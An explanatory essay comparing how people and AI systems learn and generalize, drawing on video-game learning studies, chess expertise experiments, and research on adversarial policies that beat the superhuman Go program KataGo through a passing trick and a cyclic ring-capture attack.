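EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. People and EMPA usually touched deadly objects only a few times, whereas DDQN often touched them hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them.

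Slow learning and poor generalization occurred together in the game Butterflies. DDQN won the first four levels after as few as 20,000 actions, but could not win the fifth within a million because its obstacles had a slightly different layout. EMPA won all five within 1,000 actions. However, EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of objects and their locations instead of an image, and it described rules in the same language that the games' designers had used. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might work less well where the learner's assumptions match the world less closely.

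### What happens when familiar cues disappear

People also start with useful assumptions. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much these help by removing them. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and opens a door. They then changed what players saw without changing the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no information about the goal.

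| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
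| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. These changes hurt performance less than hiding which parts of the screen were objects. In the hardest version in the table, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. Many others gave up, so 20 minutes probably understates how difficult it was.

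To check whether the changes had simply made the screen harder to read, Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program on a smaller game. It needed about 4 million actions whether objects looked familiar or not, while people needed 3,000 with familiar appearances and 6,500 without. Hiding objects among decoys made no significant difference to the program either. It learned more slowly only when platforms and ladders no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network treats similar images similarly.

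An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in Frostbite. This had no significant effect on scores in the first game, which averaged 417 points with blurring and 356 without. But the water, ice floes and igloo were still recognizable. Knowing about real birds also helps little in Frostbite, where birds push the player around. A key and a door, by contrast, show the player what to do. In the original version of the game that Dubey and colleagues designed, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. General assumptions about objects help in more games than specific knowledge, which is useful when it holds true in the game.

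### Instruction

A beginner can learn from one sentence what might otherwise take many games to discover. In the Frostbite study, Tsividis and colleagues gave one group the original instruction manual and showed another group a recording of a competent player, which lasted less than a minute and a half. The readers averaged 1,848 points in their first game and the viewers 1,144, compared with 356 for people given neither. The viewers might have copied what they saw, but the readers had only a description of the game and must have worked out their own actions from it.

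*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) tested how much advice from ordinary players helps people learn ten video games. Forty people learned from experience alone, and another forty also read a message from someone who had already played. The advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. It helped most when the rules were hard to discover and helped little in games that depended on quick reactions.

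Colas and colleagues treat advice as a second source of evidence. If T is a theory of how the game works, E the learner's own experience and L the message, then

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T).

The new factor, P(L | T), is the probability that someone who believed T would have written that message. Someone is much more likely to write "Avoid yellow" if they believe yellow objects kill than if they believe yellow objects are harmless. A single sentence can therefore rule out a large share of the possible theories before the learner takes any risk.

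This also means bad advice can prevent learning. About 11% of the messages contained errors. One player who read a warning about harmless green blocks never touched them in the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average.

### Did evolution supply the advantage?

Instruction works only if the listener already has some idea of objects, dangers and goals. People also rely on prior assumptions to learn new video games quickly. So a large part of the human advantage must come from what people bring to the task, and one possible source is evolution.

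*A Critique of Pure Learning*, a 2019 paper by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that many animals have abilities they could not have learned by trial and error in the time available. A colt, for example, can walk within hours of birth. On this view, a newborn's brain is already the product of a very long search by evolution, and learning during a single lifetime only completes it. The usual comparison between AI and people would then count all of the AI's training but only the last stage of a person's.

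Zador also identified a limit on what evolution can pass on, which he called the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most 2 bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has on the order of 10^14 connections among nearly 10^11 neurons, and it takes about 36 bits to specify where one connection leads. A complete wiring list would therefore be about 600,000 times larger than the genome. Because genes can hold only compact rules for building a brain, evolution could have given people general assumptions or a good method of learning, but not a large store of solved cases.

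Evidence from infants fits this account but doesn't prove it. According to research that Dubey and colleagues cite, two-month-old babies expect objects to move as connected wholes. They begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. Adults playing the video game depended most on the abilities that appear earliest. But babies could have learned to expect connected motion in their first two months. Lake and colleagues leave open whether these early abilities are innate or learned, since either way children have them long before they play a video game.

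Sutskever responded to the evolutionary explanation in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He accepted that evolution probably gave people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for many millions of years. But people also learn language, mathematics and coding well, and mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He took this as a sign that "people might have just better machine learning, period."

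The argument counts against the idea that people have a separate inborn talent for each skill, but it is weaker against the idea that new skills reuse old abilities. Lake and colleagues list number, space, agency and objects among the core concepts that people have early in life. Arithmetic can build on number and geometry on space, and a programmer who traces what code will do may be using the same ability to follow causes that helps a child understand a toy. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that reading and arithmetic take over brain circuits that evolved for other purposes.

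Cultures have also adapted these subjects to human learners. People designed programming languages for other people to read and write, and teachers have spent centuries finding ways to explain arithmetic. Colas and colleagues simulated this process on a small scale. Each program played a game for only two lives and wrote advice for the next, over ten generations. Performance improved in the eight games that the first generation had not already mastered, though least steadily in those whose rules or strategies were hard to put into a short message. If human culture works in a similar way, the knowledge that survives is the knowledge people find easy to pass on, and students learn it easily partly because of the subject itself.

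If people have a better general method of learning, they should keep much of their advantage when familiar cues disappear. The experiment by Dubey and colleagues allows a rough test of this. Removing all visual cues about objects made people 11 times slower. If it had the same effect in the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 actions instead of 3,000. The program needed 4 million, so people's advantage would shrink from about 1,300-fold to about 120-fold. This suggests that visual assumptions account for much of the gap, but not all. The remaining 120-fold advantage isn't a clean measure of a better learning method, because players could still rely on gravity, familiar controls and the knowledge that games have goals.

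Evolution could also have produced the better learning method itself. Sutskever suggested this when he told Patel that people have a robust sense of how well they are doing, which lets a teenager learn to drive without a teacher grading every action. He thinks emotions may shape this sense in a way that evolution has fixed. So his reply is best understood as a claim that people inherited something simple and general, which also helps with tasks that did not exist when it evolved.

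### Which accounts predict generalization?

Stored patterns give a chess player coverage of parts of positions, which the player can combine. If five chunks describe a position, there are about 2.6 × 10^21 ways to choose five from 50,000. Most of these combinations could not occur on a real board, but even if only one in a billion could, that would leave over two trillion, far more than the number of positions any player has seen. The pattern account therefore predicts that experts do well with new arrangements of familiar parts and much worse when the parts themselves are unfamiliar. Templates extend this range only as far as their slots allow.

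It is unclear how well skill from deliberate practice should generalize, since a player could use the practice to memorize patterns or to understand principles. Planning should generalize better, because someone who knows the rules can work out the consequences of a move in any position. But a player usually has to stop looking ahead before the end of the game and judge the resulting position, and that judgement may depend on familiar patterns. If it does, planning can correct a misleading pattern only when the consequences of following it appear within the few moves the player looks ahead.

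Model building predicts the widest generalization. A causal model can apply to a new level, layout or goal without further practice, and a rule stated in words applies to cases that neither the speaker nor the listener has met. Both depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a game that showed a robot and a princess, with extra rewards hidden in the empty space. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

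## How well does human expertise hold up in unfamiliar situations?

The argument from the experience gap depends on human experts having learned something that generalizes. Psychologists have tested this by changing experts' tasks and measuring how much of their advantage over less skilled people remains. In most of these experiments the advantage shrinks, and in some it disappears.

### Memory for chess positions

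In the best-known test, Chase and Simon gave three chess players a five-second memory task. When the pieces were placed at random instead of in a position from a real game, the master's advantage largely disappeared. A random position contains few familiar patterns, so a master has to remember it almost piece by piece, as a beginner does. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) cites this result as evidence that expertise is brittle.

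Chase and Simon's experiment had only three players, so it could easily have missed a small advantage for stronger players on random chess positions. Gobet and Simon later collected the experiments that had shown players truly random positions of at least 20 pieces for ten seconds or less. Stronger players remembered more in all of them except Chase and Simon's. This is probably because even a random arrangement contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and stronger players, who know more patterns, notice more of them.

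Much smaller changes also impair memory. *Mental Imagery and Chunks* reports an experiment in which 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, recalled positions much less well when the pieces stood on the corners where squares meet instead of in the middle of squares. This matched the prediction of a computer model, which was based on the assumption that players must mentally move each piece back to the middle of a square before they can recognize a pattern. According to *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), players also remember less when they see the mirror image of a position. Masters therefore seem to store patterns together with their exact location, even though a knight attacks the same way on either side of the board.

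These tests measure memory, and a master can still analyse a random position that stays in view. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* tested both memory and analysis in players who specialize in particular areas of chess. On positions from their own area, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation (about 200 rating points) above them in general skill. They also searched more deeply in their own area and considered fewer alternatives. Specialists who face an unfamiliar kind of position therefore lose a substantial advantage but keep their general chess skill.

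### When a familiar solution hides a better one

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution prevents people from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. One method solved the first five puzzles, and over 80% of participants kept using it on the next two, which also had a shorter solution. When only the shorter method worked, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five puzzles.

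Luchins's participants had learned their method only minutes earlier. To test experts, Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong chess players a position with two forced wins and asked for the shorter one. One win took five moves and used smothered mate, a sequence that all young players learn. In it, a player gives up the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. The other win was less familiar but took only three moves. Players who missed the shorter win then saw a nearly identical position, with one bishop moved so that smothered mate was impossible. A group of weaker players saw only this second position.

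| Players | Found the shorter win when smothered mate was possible | Found it when smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A amateurs | not shown | 63% |
| Class B amateurs | not shown | 13% |
| Class C amateurs (average players) | not shown | 0% |

With the familiar win on the board, Masters did about as well as Class B amateurs did without it. Masters are rated about 600 points higher, a gap at which the stronger player normally scores about 97%. A second experiment found a similar effect when 36 other experts looked for the best move in four more ordinary positions. International Masters and grandmasters found it 92% of the time, compared with 91% for amateurs rated about 600 points lower who played with the familiar solution removed. The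 same comparison gave 69% and 66% for Masters, and 35% and 47% for Candidate Masters.

All the experts who failed had looked for a better solution after noticing smothered mate, and for about as long as those who succeeded. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains why this did not help. Eye movements showed that a player's first idea kept drawing attention to the parts of the board that fitted it, even while the player believed they were looking for alternatives. Other experts do not expect this failure. Twelve who saw both solutions to the smothered mate problem predicted that 74% of Masters would find the shorter one.

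The strongest players mostly resisted the effect. All six grandmasters in the first experiment noticed smothered mate first, then found the shorter win a median of seven seconds later. A third experiment gave twelve specialists in one opening a harder test. They all knew a standard plan and knew that it fails when a certain bishop stands on a certain square. In the test position the bishop stood there, but a knight had also moved, so the plan worked. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the other seven players did, although most of those seven considered the plan before rejecting it.

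Bilalić and colleagues conclude that experts can be inflexible but become less so as their expertise grows. They attribute the grandmasters' flexibility to better knowledge, which helps players notice small differences between positions and judge them correctly. Better knowledge could mean a larger store of finely distinguished patterns or a better understanding of why a plan works. The experiments do not show which.

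### Changed rules in bridge and tax law

Bridge is a card game in which two pairs of partners bid on how many rounds they will win and then play out their cards. The psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play altered versions of it against a computer. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) reports that one version had a new bidding procedure. Changes to the game's deeper structure hurt experts more than novices, while changes to its appearance hurt novices more.

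Kilov cites the bridge experiments as evidence that expertise reduces flexibility. But Bilalić and colleagues point out that the experts still beat the novices at the altered game. Both statements can be true. If E and N are the average scores of experts and novices before the change, and E′ and N′ their scores after it, then the experts lost more when

E − E′ > N − N′,

but they became worse than the novices only if E′ < N′. Suppose that experts fall from 90 points to 70 and novices from 50 to 45. The experts have lost four times as much and are still 25 points ahead. Experts also have more skill to lose, so a larger drop is weak evidence that their skill was narrow.

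Bilalić and colleagues also object that changing a game's rules creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This is a fair defence of the players, but skill that generalizes widely should carry over to a closely related game. The bridge results support a weaker version of Lake and colleagues' claim about Go players on a new board, since much of the experts' skill carried over but some of their habits hindered them.

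The results for tax law are less favourable to experts. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students in an introductory tax course with practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Participants read a decided case and then worked on a new problem. In the first experiment, both groups made limited use of the case. When the researchers tried to help by encouraging participants to process the case in a more useful way and by supplying several cases, the students improved but the experts got worse.

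Marchant and colleagues traced this decline to the more experienced practitioners. The help had brought to mind a well-practised rule, which interfered with what they had just read. As Wiley describes the study, the new information concerned a law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, and the expert accountants were less likely than the novices to apply it correctly (E′ < N′ in the notation above).

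Tax experts can still carry a principle from one case to another. In *The Use of Analogy in Legal Argument* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1993), 63 graduate students and 38 professionals read three cases before solving a problem. One case shared the problem's legal structure, one resembled it only on the surface and one was unrelated. Both groups drew heavily on the structurally similar case and almost ignored the superficially similar one. This probably differs from the earlier result because no strong habit competed with the right answer in this experiment.

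### Transfer to related tasks

Kilov also collects evidence that medical skill is narrow. Skill at one surgical procedure does not carry over even to closely related ones. In a study of keyhole surgeons using a virtual reality simulator, only earlier experience with the same simulator predicted their scores. Years of practice and number of operations performed did not. Expert radiologists were no better than other people at finding the character Waldo in a crowded picture, and neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart patients.

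The simulator result is hard to interpret, because Kilov also cites a finding that simulator scores poorly predict performance on live patients. If the simulator measures something other than surgical skill, a surgeon's ordinary score on it is weak evidence of how they would handle an unusual operation. Similarly, the Waldo result shows that radiologists have not become better at searching pictures in general, but reading an X-ray of a rare disease would better test whether their expertise is robust.

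Some findings of this type have also failed to replicate. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container, supposedly because they think about liquids in terms of not spilling them. A more controlled replication, which Bilalić and colleagues mention, found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

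### Routine and adaptive expertise

Experts may differ in how well they cope with change because they learned in different ways. In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate as long as conditions stay the same, from adaptive experts, who understand why their procedures work and can therefore modify them. They thought people are more likely to become adaptive if their work varies and if the people around them value understanding as well as quick results.

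Next Level Lab (2021), a research group at Harvard, gives the example of Malik, a metal caster who loses his job when manufacturing methods change. He has learned the details of making casts with consistent dimensions and a smooth finish, and he has also learned how different metals respond to heat. The details of his old process may be useless to a new employer, but his knowledge of how metals behave should still help him work out a different process.

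In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane uses the term "cognitive entrenchment" for a state in which a person's organized knowledge of a field has become very stable. He argues that entrenchment depends on the task environment and on where experts direct their attention, as well as on how much expertise they have, so experts can avoid it.

Calling people adaptive explains little if we do so only after they have coped with something new. We need a measure that does not depend on the outcome, such as whether a person can explain why a procedure works. Chess ratings provide a rough one, since Bilalić and colleagues knew who the strongest players were before testing their flexibility. They see a similar pattern in a study of bushfire fighters. Most of the experts contradicted themselves about how a fire would spread when the researchers changed the context of the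 problem, but the one senior expert did not. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single person.

### Do experts do "more with less"?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that intelligence consists in doing "more with less". An intelligent person summarizes many details in a few compact ideas and reuses those ideas by analogy, with small changes. Their main example is the inverse square law, by which an effect weakens with the square of the distance r from its source:

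strength ∝ 1/r².

Physicists use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric forces and sound. A calculator, by contrast, has many efficient procedures for arithmetic but cannot combine them into a method for a new kind of problem, so Krakauer and colleagues say it has capability but not intelligence. They think language models have so far shown only capability, and that a gifted mathematician is much more than a large collection of calculators.

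In one line of research, monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols by trial and error. Brain cells in both species came to represent which set applied. A person given a verbal explanation could develop the same pattern of brain activity within minutes.

Kilov replies that this standard would exclude most human experts. He begins with evidence that people rarely find analogies unprompted. In a well-known experiment, participants read about a general who split up his army and attacked a fortress along several roads. They then had to work out how doctors could destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 participants found it when nobody told them the story was relevant. With a hint, everyone found it in one experiment and 76% found at least part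 of it in another.

People may fail to apply a method to a new problem even with a hint. Only 50–68% of students could apply a method from one mathematics problem to another after researchers told them which numbers corresponded. Kilov concludes that people need specific knowledge of a subject both to notice an analogy and to use it. *Analogy Expertise and Experience* similarly argues that lawyers' training and experience affect which cases they see as similar.

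Kilov thinks experts usually look flexible because they have met so many variations that situations that seem new to an observer are familiar to them. He thinks competition makes their knowledge more specialized. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could beat a weak player with any opening, but only a few openings would work against an equal. Kilov therefore compares expertise to an archipelago of separate skills. He argues that if we call such experts intelligent, we should say the same of an AI system made of millions of specialized modules.

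Several of his examples support this claim less well than he suggests. He writes that less experienced chess players found the better solution that experts overlooked. But in the first of Bilalić and colleagues' experiments, every weaker player who saw the position with both solutions missed the better one, and the grandmasters found it. The results contradict the idea that players become more vulnerable to the Einstellung effect as they gain expertise.

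Kilov also describes a 1998 event in which Garry Kasparov and his opponent each had a computer's help. Kasparov drew 3–3 with a player he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. Kilov takes this as evidence that Kasparov's dominance rested on pattern recognition and rapid calculation. But the computers took over only the calculation, so knowing more strategic patterns should still have given Kasparov an advantage. Six games are a small sample, but they suggest that calculation mattered more than pattern recognition, and calculation also works in positions a player has never seen.

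Finally, Kilov argues that luck may explain why a few scientists make one great discovery after another. If 10,000 people each flip a coin 20 times, he writes, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point. But luck in finding a law does not limit what people can do with it afterwards. A student who learns the inverse square law can apply it to a case its discoverer never considered.

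Krakauer and colleagues have a different problem, which is that their best examples are among the greatest achievements of science, while Kilov says ordinary experts in chess, tax and medicine depend much more on the details of their field. Kilov also accepts that real transfer between fields sometimes occurs, so he and Krakauer's group disagree mainly about how common it is and whether intelligence requires it.

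He argues that people and AI systems should be held to the same standard when deciding what counts as intelligence. This argument does not show that they fail in similar ways, or explain why people need so much less practice. Two players could both rely on stored patterns but differ in how well they combine those patterns and in what they can do when no pattern fits.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further than Kilov and argue that the human species is itself specialized. People adapt very well to tasks like those they evolved for, but even Carlsen plays chess badly by the standards of computers. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory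 or data, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. This may be true, but people can be weaker than computers and still be robust. Carlsen's losses to chess programs don't show that he makes senseless moves in strange positions.

### Losing an advantage and failing outright

In most of the experiments, experts lose an advantage in unfamiliar situations, and their performance drops towards that of an ordinary competent person. This is different from failing outright, which means making a mistake that a beginner would avoid.

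| Unfamiliar situation | Result for experts | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random chess positions | Remembered slightly more than weaker players | Lost most of an advantage |
| Chess problems with a tempting familiar solution | Fell by about 600 rating points, except the strongest players | Lost an advantage |
| Bridge with changed rules | Lost more than novices but still beat them | Lost part of an advantage |
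| Surgical simulator | Experience of surgery did not predict scores | No advantage carried over |
| Searching for Waldo | Radiologists did no better than other people | No advantage carried over |
| New tax law | Applied it correctly less often than novices | Failed outright on one rule |

Expertise came close to failing outright on one of the chess problems. In most of the positions the familiar move was good but not the best, whereas in this one it led to a forced loss. A quarter of the International Masters and grandmasters missed the best move, as did 87% of the Candidate Masters. When the familiar solution was removed, 88% of Class B amateurs found the best move, but they had not faced the same temptation. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the original problems to several weaker players, who did far worse than the Candidate Masters, so experts are not the only ones tempted by the familiar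 move. In a later eye-tracking experiment with a different problem, all the experts and most of the novices avoided a familiar move that was a blunder.

The accountants are the clearest exception, because they had an old habit to overcome and the students didn't. The accountants' mistake was still limited. They applied a rule that had served them well to a case that a new law had exempted from it, and they could presumably have corrected this once someone pointed it out.

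Such mistakes can still be disastrous. Bilalić and colleagues cite research on accidents in which experienced nuclear power station controllers kept to their usual routines after a malfunction made those routines wrong. A beginner could not have run the station at all, so we can judge how strange a mistake is by comparing experts with beginners, but not how much harm it does.

Human experts rarely fail outright, probably because they can fall back on ordinary abilities. A chess master who recognizes nothing in a position still knows how the pieces move and can check whether the opponent is threatening to take one. A program that has learned only one game, by playing against itself, lacks such general knowledge, so when its learned judgement is wrong, it can rely only on its search.

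## How do weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs?

Human experts in unfamiliar situations usually drop to the level of an ordinary competent player. KataGo is far stronger than any professional in normal games, but in unfamiliar positions it can play much worse than an ordinary competent player. Wang and colleagues trained opponents that make it lose large groups of stones a beginner could have saved, and human players have since learned to exploit the same weakness.

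### Groups, liberties and eyes

Go players put black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six between them. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board.

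An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds. A group with one eye can still die, because the opponent can fill all its outside liberties and then play in the eye. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and the usual rules forbid placing a stone that has no liberties unless it captures something. A group is alive if its owner can keep it, and dead if the opponent can capture it whatever the owner does. When two opposing groups trap each other and neither has two eyes, each player races to fill the other's liberties first.

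A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player with more stones and territory wins.

### Training an opponent for one victim

An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. Wang and colleagues' adversary learns much as KataGo does in self-play, except that it plays every game against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trains only on its own turns, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

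The researchers did not look at the weights inside KataGo's network, but they could give the network any position and read its output. They used this to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary self-play program looks ahead by choosing the most promising move for both sides, so it assumes that its opponent plays as it would. The adversary's search treats the two players differently:

- At its own turns, it follows the move a with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), the same rule that AlphaGo Zero uses.
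- At KataGo's turns, it draws a move at random from the probabilities that KataGo's network gives for position s.

An ordinary search gives a low value to a trap that a good reply would refute, but the adversary's search gives it a high value if KataGo's network is unlikely to propose that reply.

The prediction is imperfect because it uses the network's first proposals, while KataGo normally searches before it moves. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

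The adversary started with random weights, in a network that needs about 48 times less computation per position than KataGo's. It would have lost every early game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues trained it on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. It first played an early version of KataGo without search. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to the strongest version with increasing amounts of search. The longest curriculum had 28 stages and ended at 131,072 visits per move.

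Someone could also beat KataGo by training a better Go program, or by giving an equally good one more time to search. Wang and colleagues did not want to count that as an attack, so they recorded how much computation the adversary used and tested whether weak players could beat the adversary.

### Getting the program to pass

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

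*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how an adversary beat KataGo. The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It then places a few stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo is apparently far ahead, so it passes too, and the game ends.

The result depends on how the computer counts territory. An empty area belongs to a player only if it borders that player's stones and no others. The adversary's corner meets this condition, but KataGo's much larger area also borders stray enemy stones, so KataGo gets no points for the empty part. KataGo could have captured those stones if it had kept playing.

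Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After KataGo's last stone, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, although it was one pass away from losing by 86. The adversary's network put the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the true figure of 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions correctly.

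Even a simple script could exploit the weakness. It placed stones at random in the outermost part of the board still available and won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. With search at 32 visits per move, however, KataGo no longer lost to the trained adversary.

A hand-written rule stopped the exploit. It allows KataGo to pass only when every remaining legal move lies inside territory that the opponent could not take even with unlimited moves in a row. With it, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against the adversary. But in some positions, the rule forces KataGo to play in a corner that both players should leave alone, and KataGo loses its stones there.

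### How the cyclic attack works

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against KataGo with the passing rule. The adversary found several weaknesses in turn. After about 220 million training steps, it was capturing large groups with few liberties left, which worked only when KataGo did not search. From about 270 million steps, it mostly used the cyclic attack, in which it captures a large ring of KataGo's stones.

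One game, which a Go expert on the team analysed, shows how this happens. KataGo had Black and used 1,600 visits per move.

1. The adversary opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was already above 90%, and the expert agreed that it had a large advantage.
2. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group in one quarter of the board that a player would normally judge dead. Elsewhere it stayed near the edges, which left KataGo in control of the centre.
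3. KataGo's stones closed around the small group until they linked up with themselves and formed a ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary used its apparently dead stones to help surround the ring from outside. This took more than 100 moves. KataGo was so far ahead in the area that it could apparently afford to ignore many of them.
5. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and after the adversary's next stone nothing could save the ring.
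6. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

In such games, KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's forecasts are less confident and change more slowly.

Losing the ring decides the game because its owner loses a point for each captured stone and the opponent gains one, so a ring of 50 stones is worth about 100 points. When the attack fails, the adversary has given up most of the board and gained nothing in return. In the sample games at ten million visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5.

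### More search did not stop it

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games in this table.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits. At 512 visits, it is over 600 Elo points above the best human player. At ten million visits, it examines almost 17,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary, and a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

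The last two percentages are rough because each comes from only 50 games. The true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. The percentages may also understate how vulnerable KataGo is. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at one million visits, but in five of those it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. When it predicted KataGo's replies more accurately, it found the right move in all five. If it had won those five games, it would have scored 92%.

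More search still helps KataGo. The expert took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

But with further training against deeper search, the adversary learned to set traps further ahead. In games against KataGo at ten million visits, the last chance to escape came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also let KataGo search for a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

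The adversary's training took about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and a version trained with 4.7% already won 65% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. This fits the prediction that a player who relies on coverage will have weaknesses that take relatively little computation to find. The complete attack still took 2,223 days on one graphics processor, more than four times the 513 days that KataGo's developer needed to train the 2019 version, which was already strong enough to beat other superhuman programs.

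### Does it work on other programs?

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, using the same attack. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so its opponents' moves kept differing from its predictions.

These rates are low, but Gleave and colleagues point out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1% of games against such programs. One of the researchers said in an online discussion that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-rated human would rank among the best 250 in the world, whereas this adversary loses to beginners.

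Despite the low rates, other programs also misjudge groups in rings. Wu, who created KataGo, gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three made the same bad misjudgments as KataGo. The adversary had learned to steer KataGo into these positions, but other programs choose different moves along the way. A person who could adapt to those moves should do better than the adversary, and Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, did. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's website.

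Timbers and colleagues had proposed measuring how hard a player's weaknesses are to find, and they attacked a copy of AlphaZero with a similar method. Their program won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues could only estimate that copy's strength as somewhere between the human top 300 and slightly superhuman.

### A person learns the attack

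Pelrine is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank according to the Financial Times. He studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. On the online server KGS he faced JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that other people had set up and the strongest program available there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

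Pelrine also won after giving the program a handicap of three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A professional with a nine-stone advantage would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Wang and colleagues describe only one game at that handicap. By move 141 Pelrine had surrounded the ring, but his own position had so many gaps that the program could easily have escaped. It did not, and it resigned at move 227.

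To beat the program, the player makes a small group in its territory and lets the program surround it. The player then surrounds the surrounding stones from a distance and slowly fills their liberties, while keeping enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method of this kind. It tells players not to worry if the race to fill liberties appears lost, because the program will often play elsewhere instead of defending its group.

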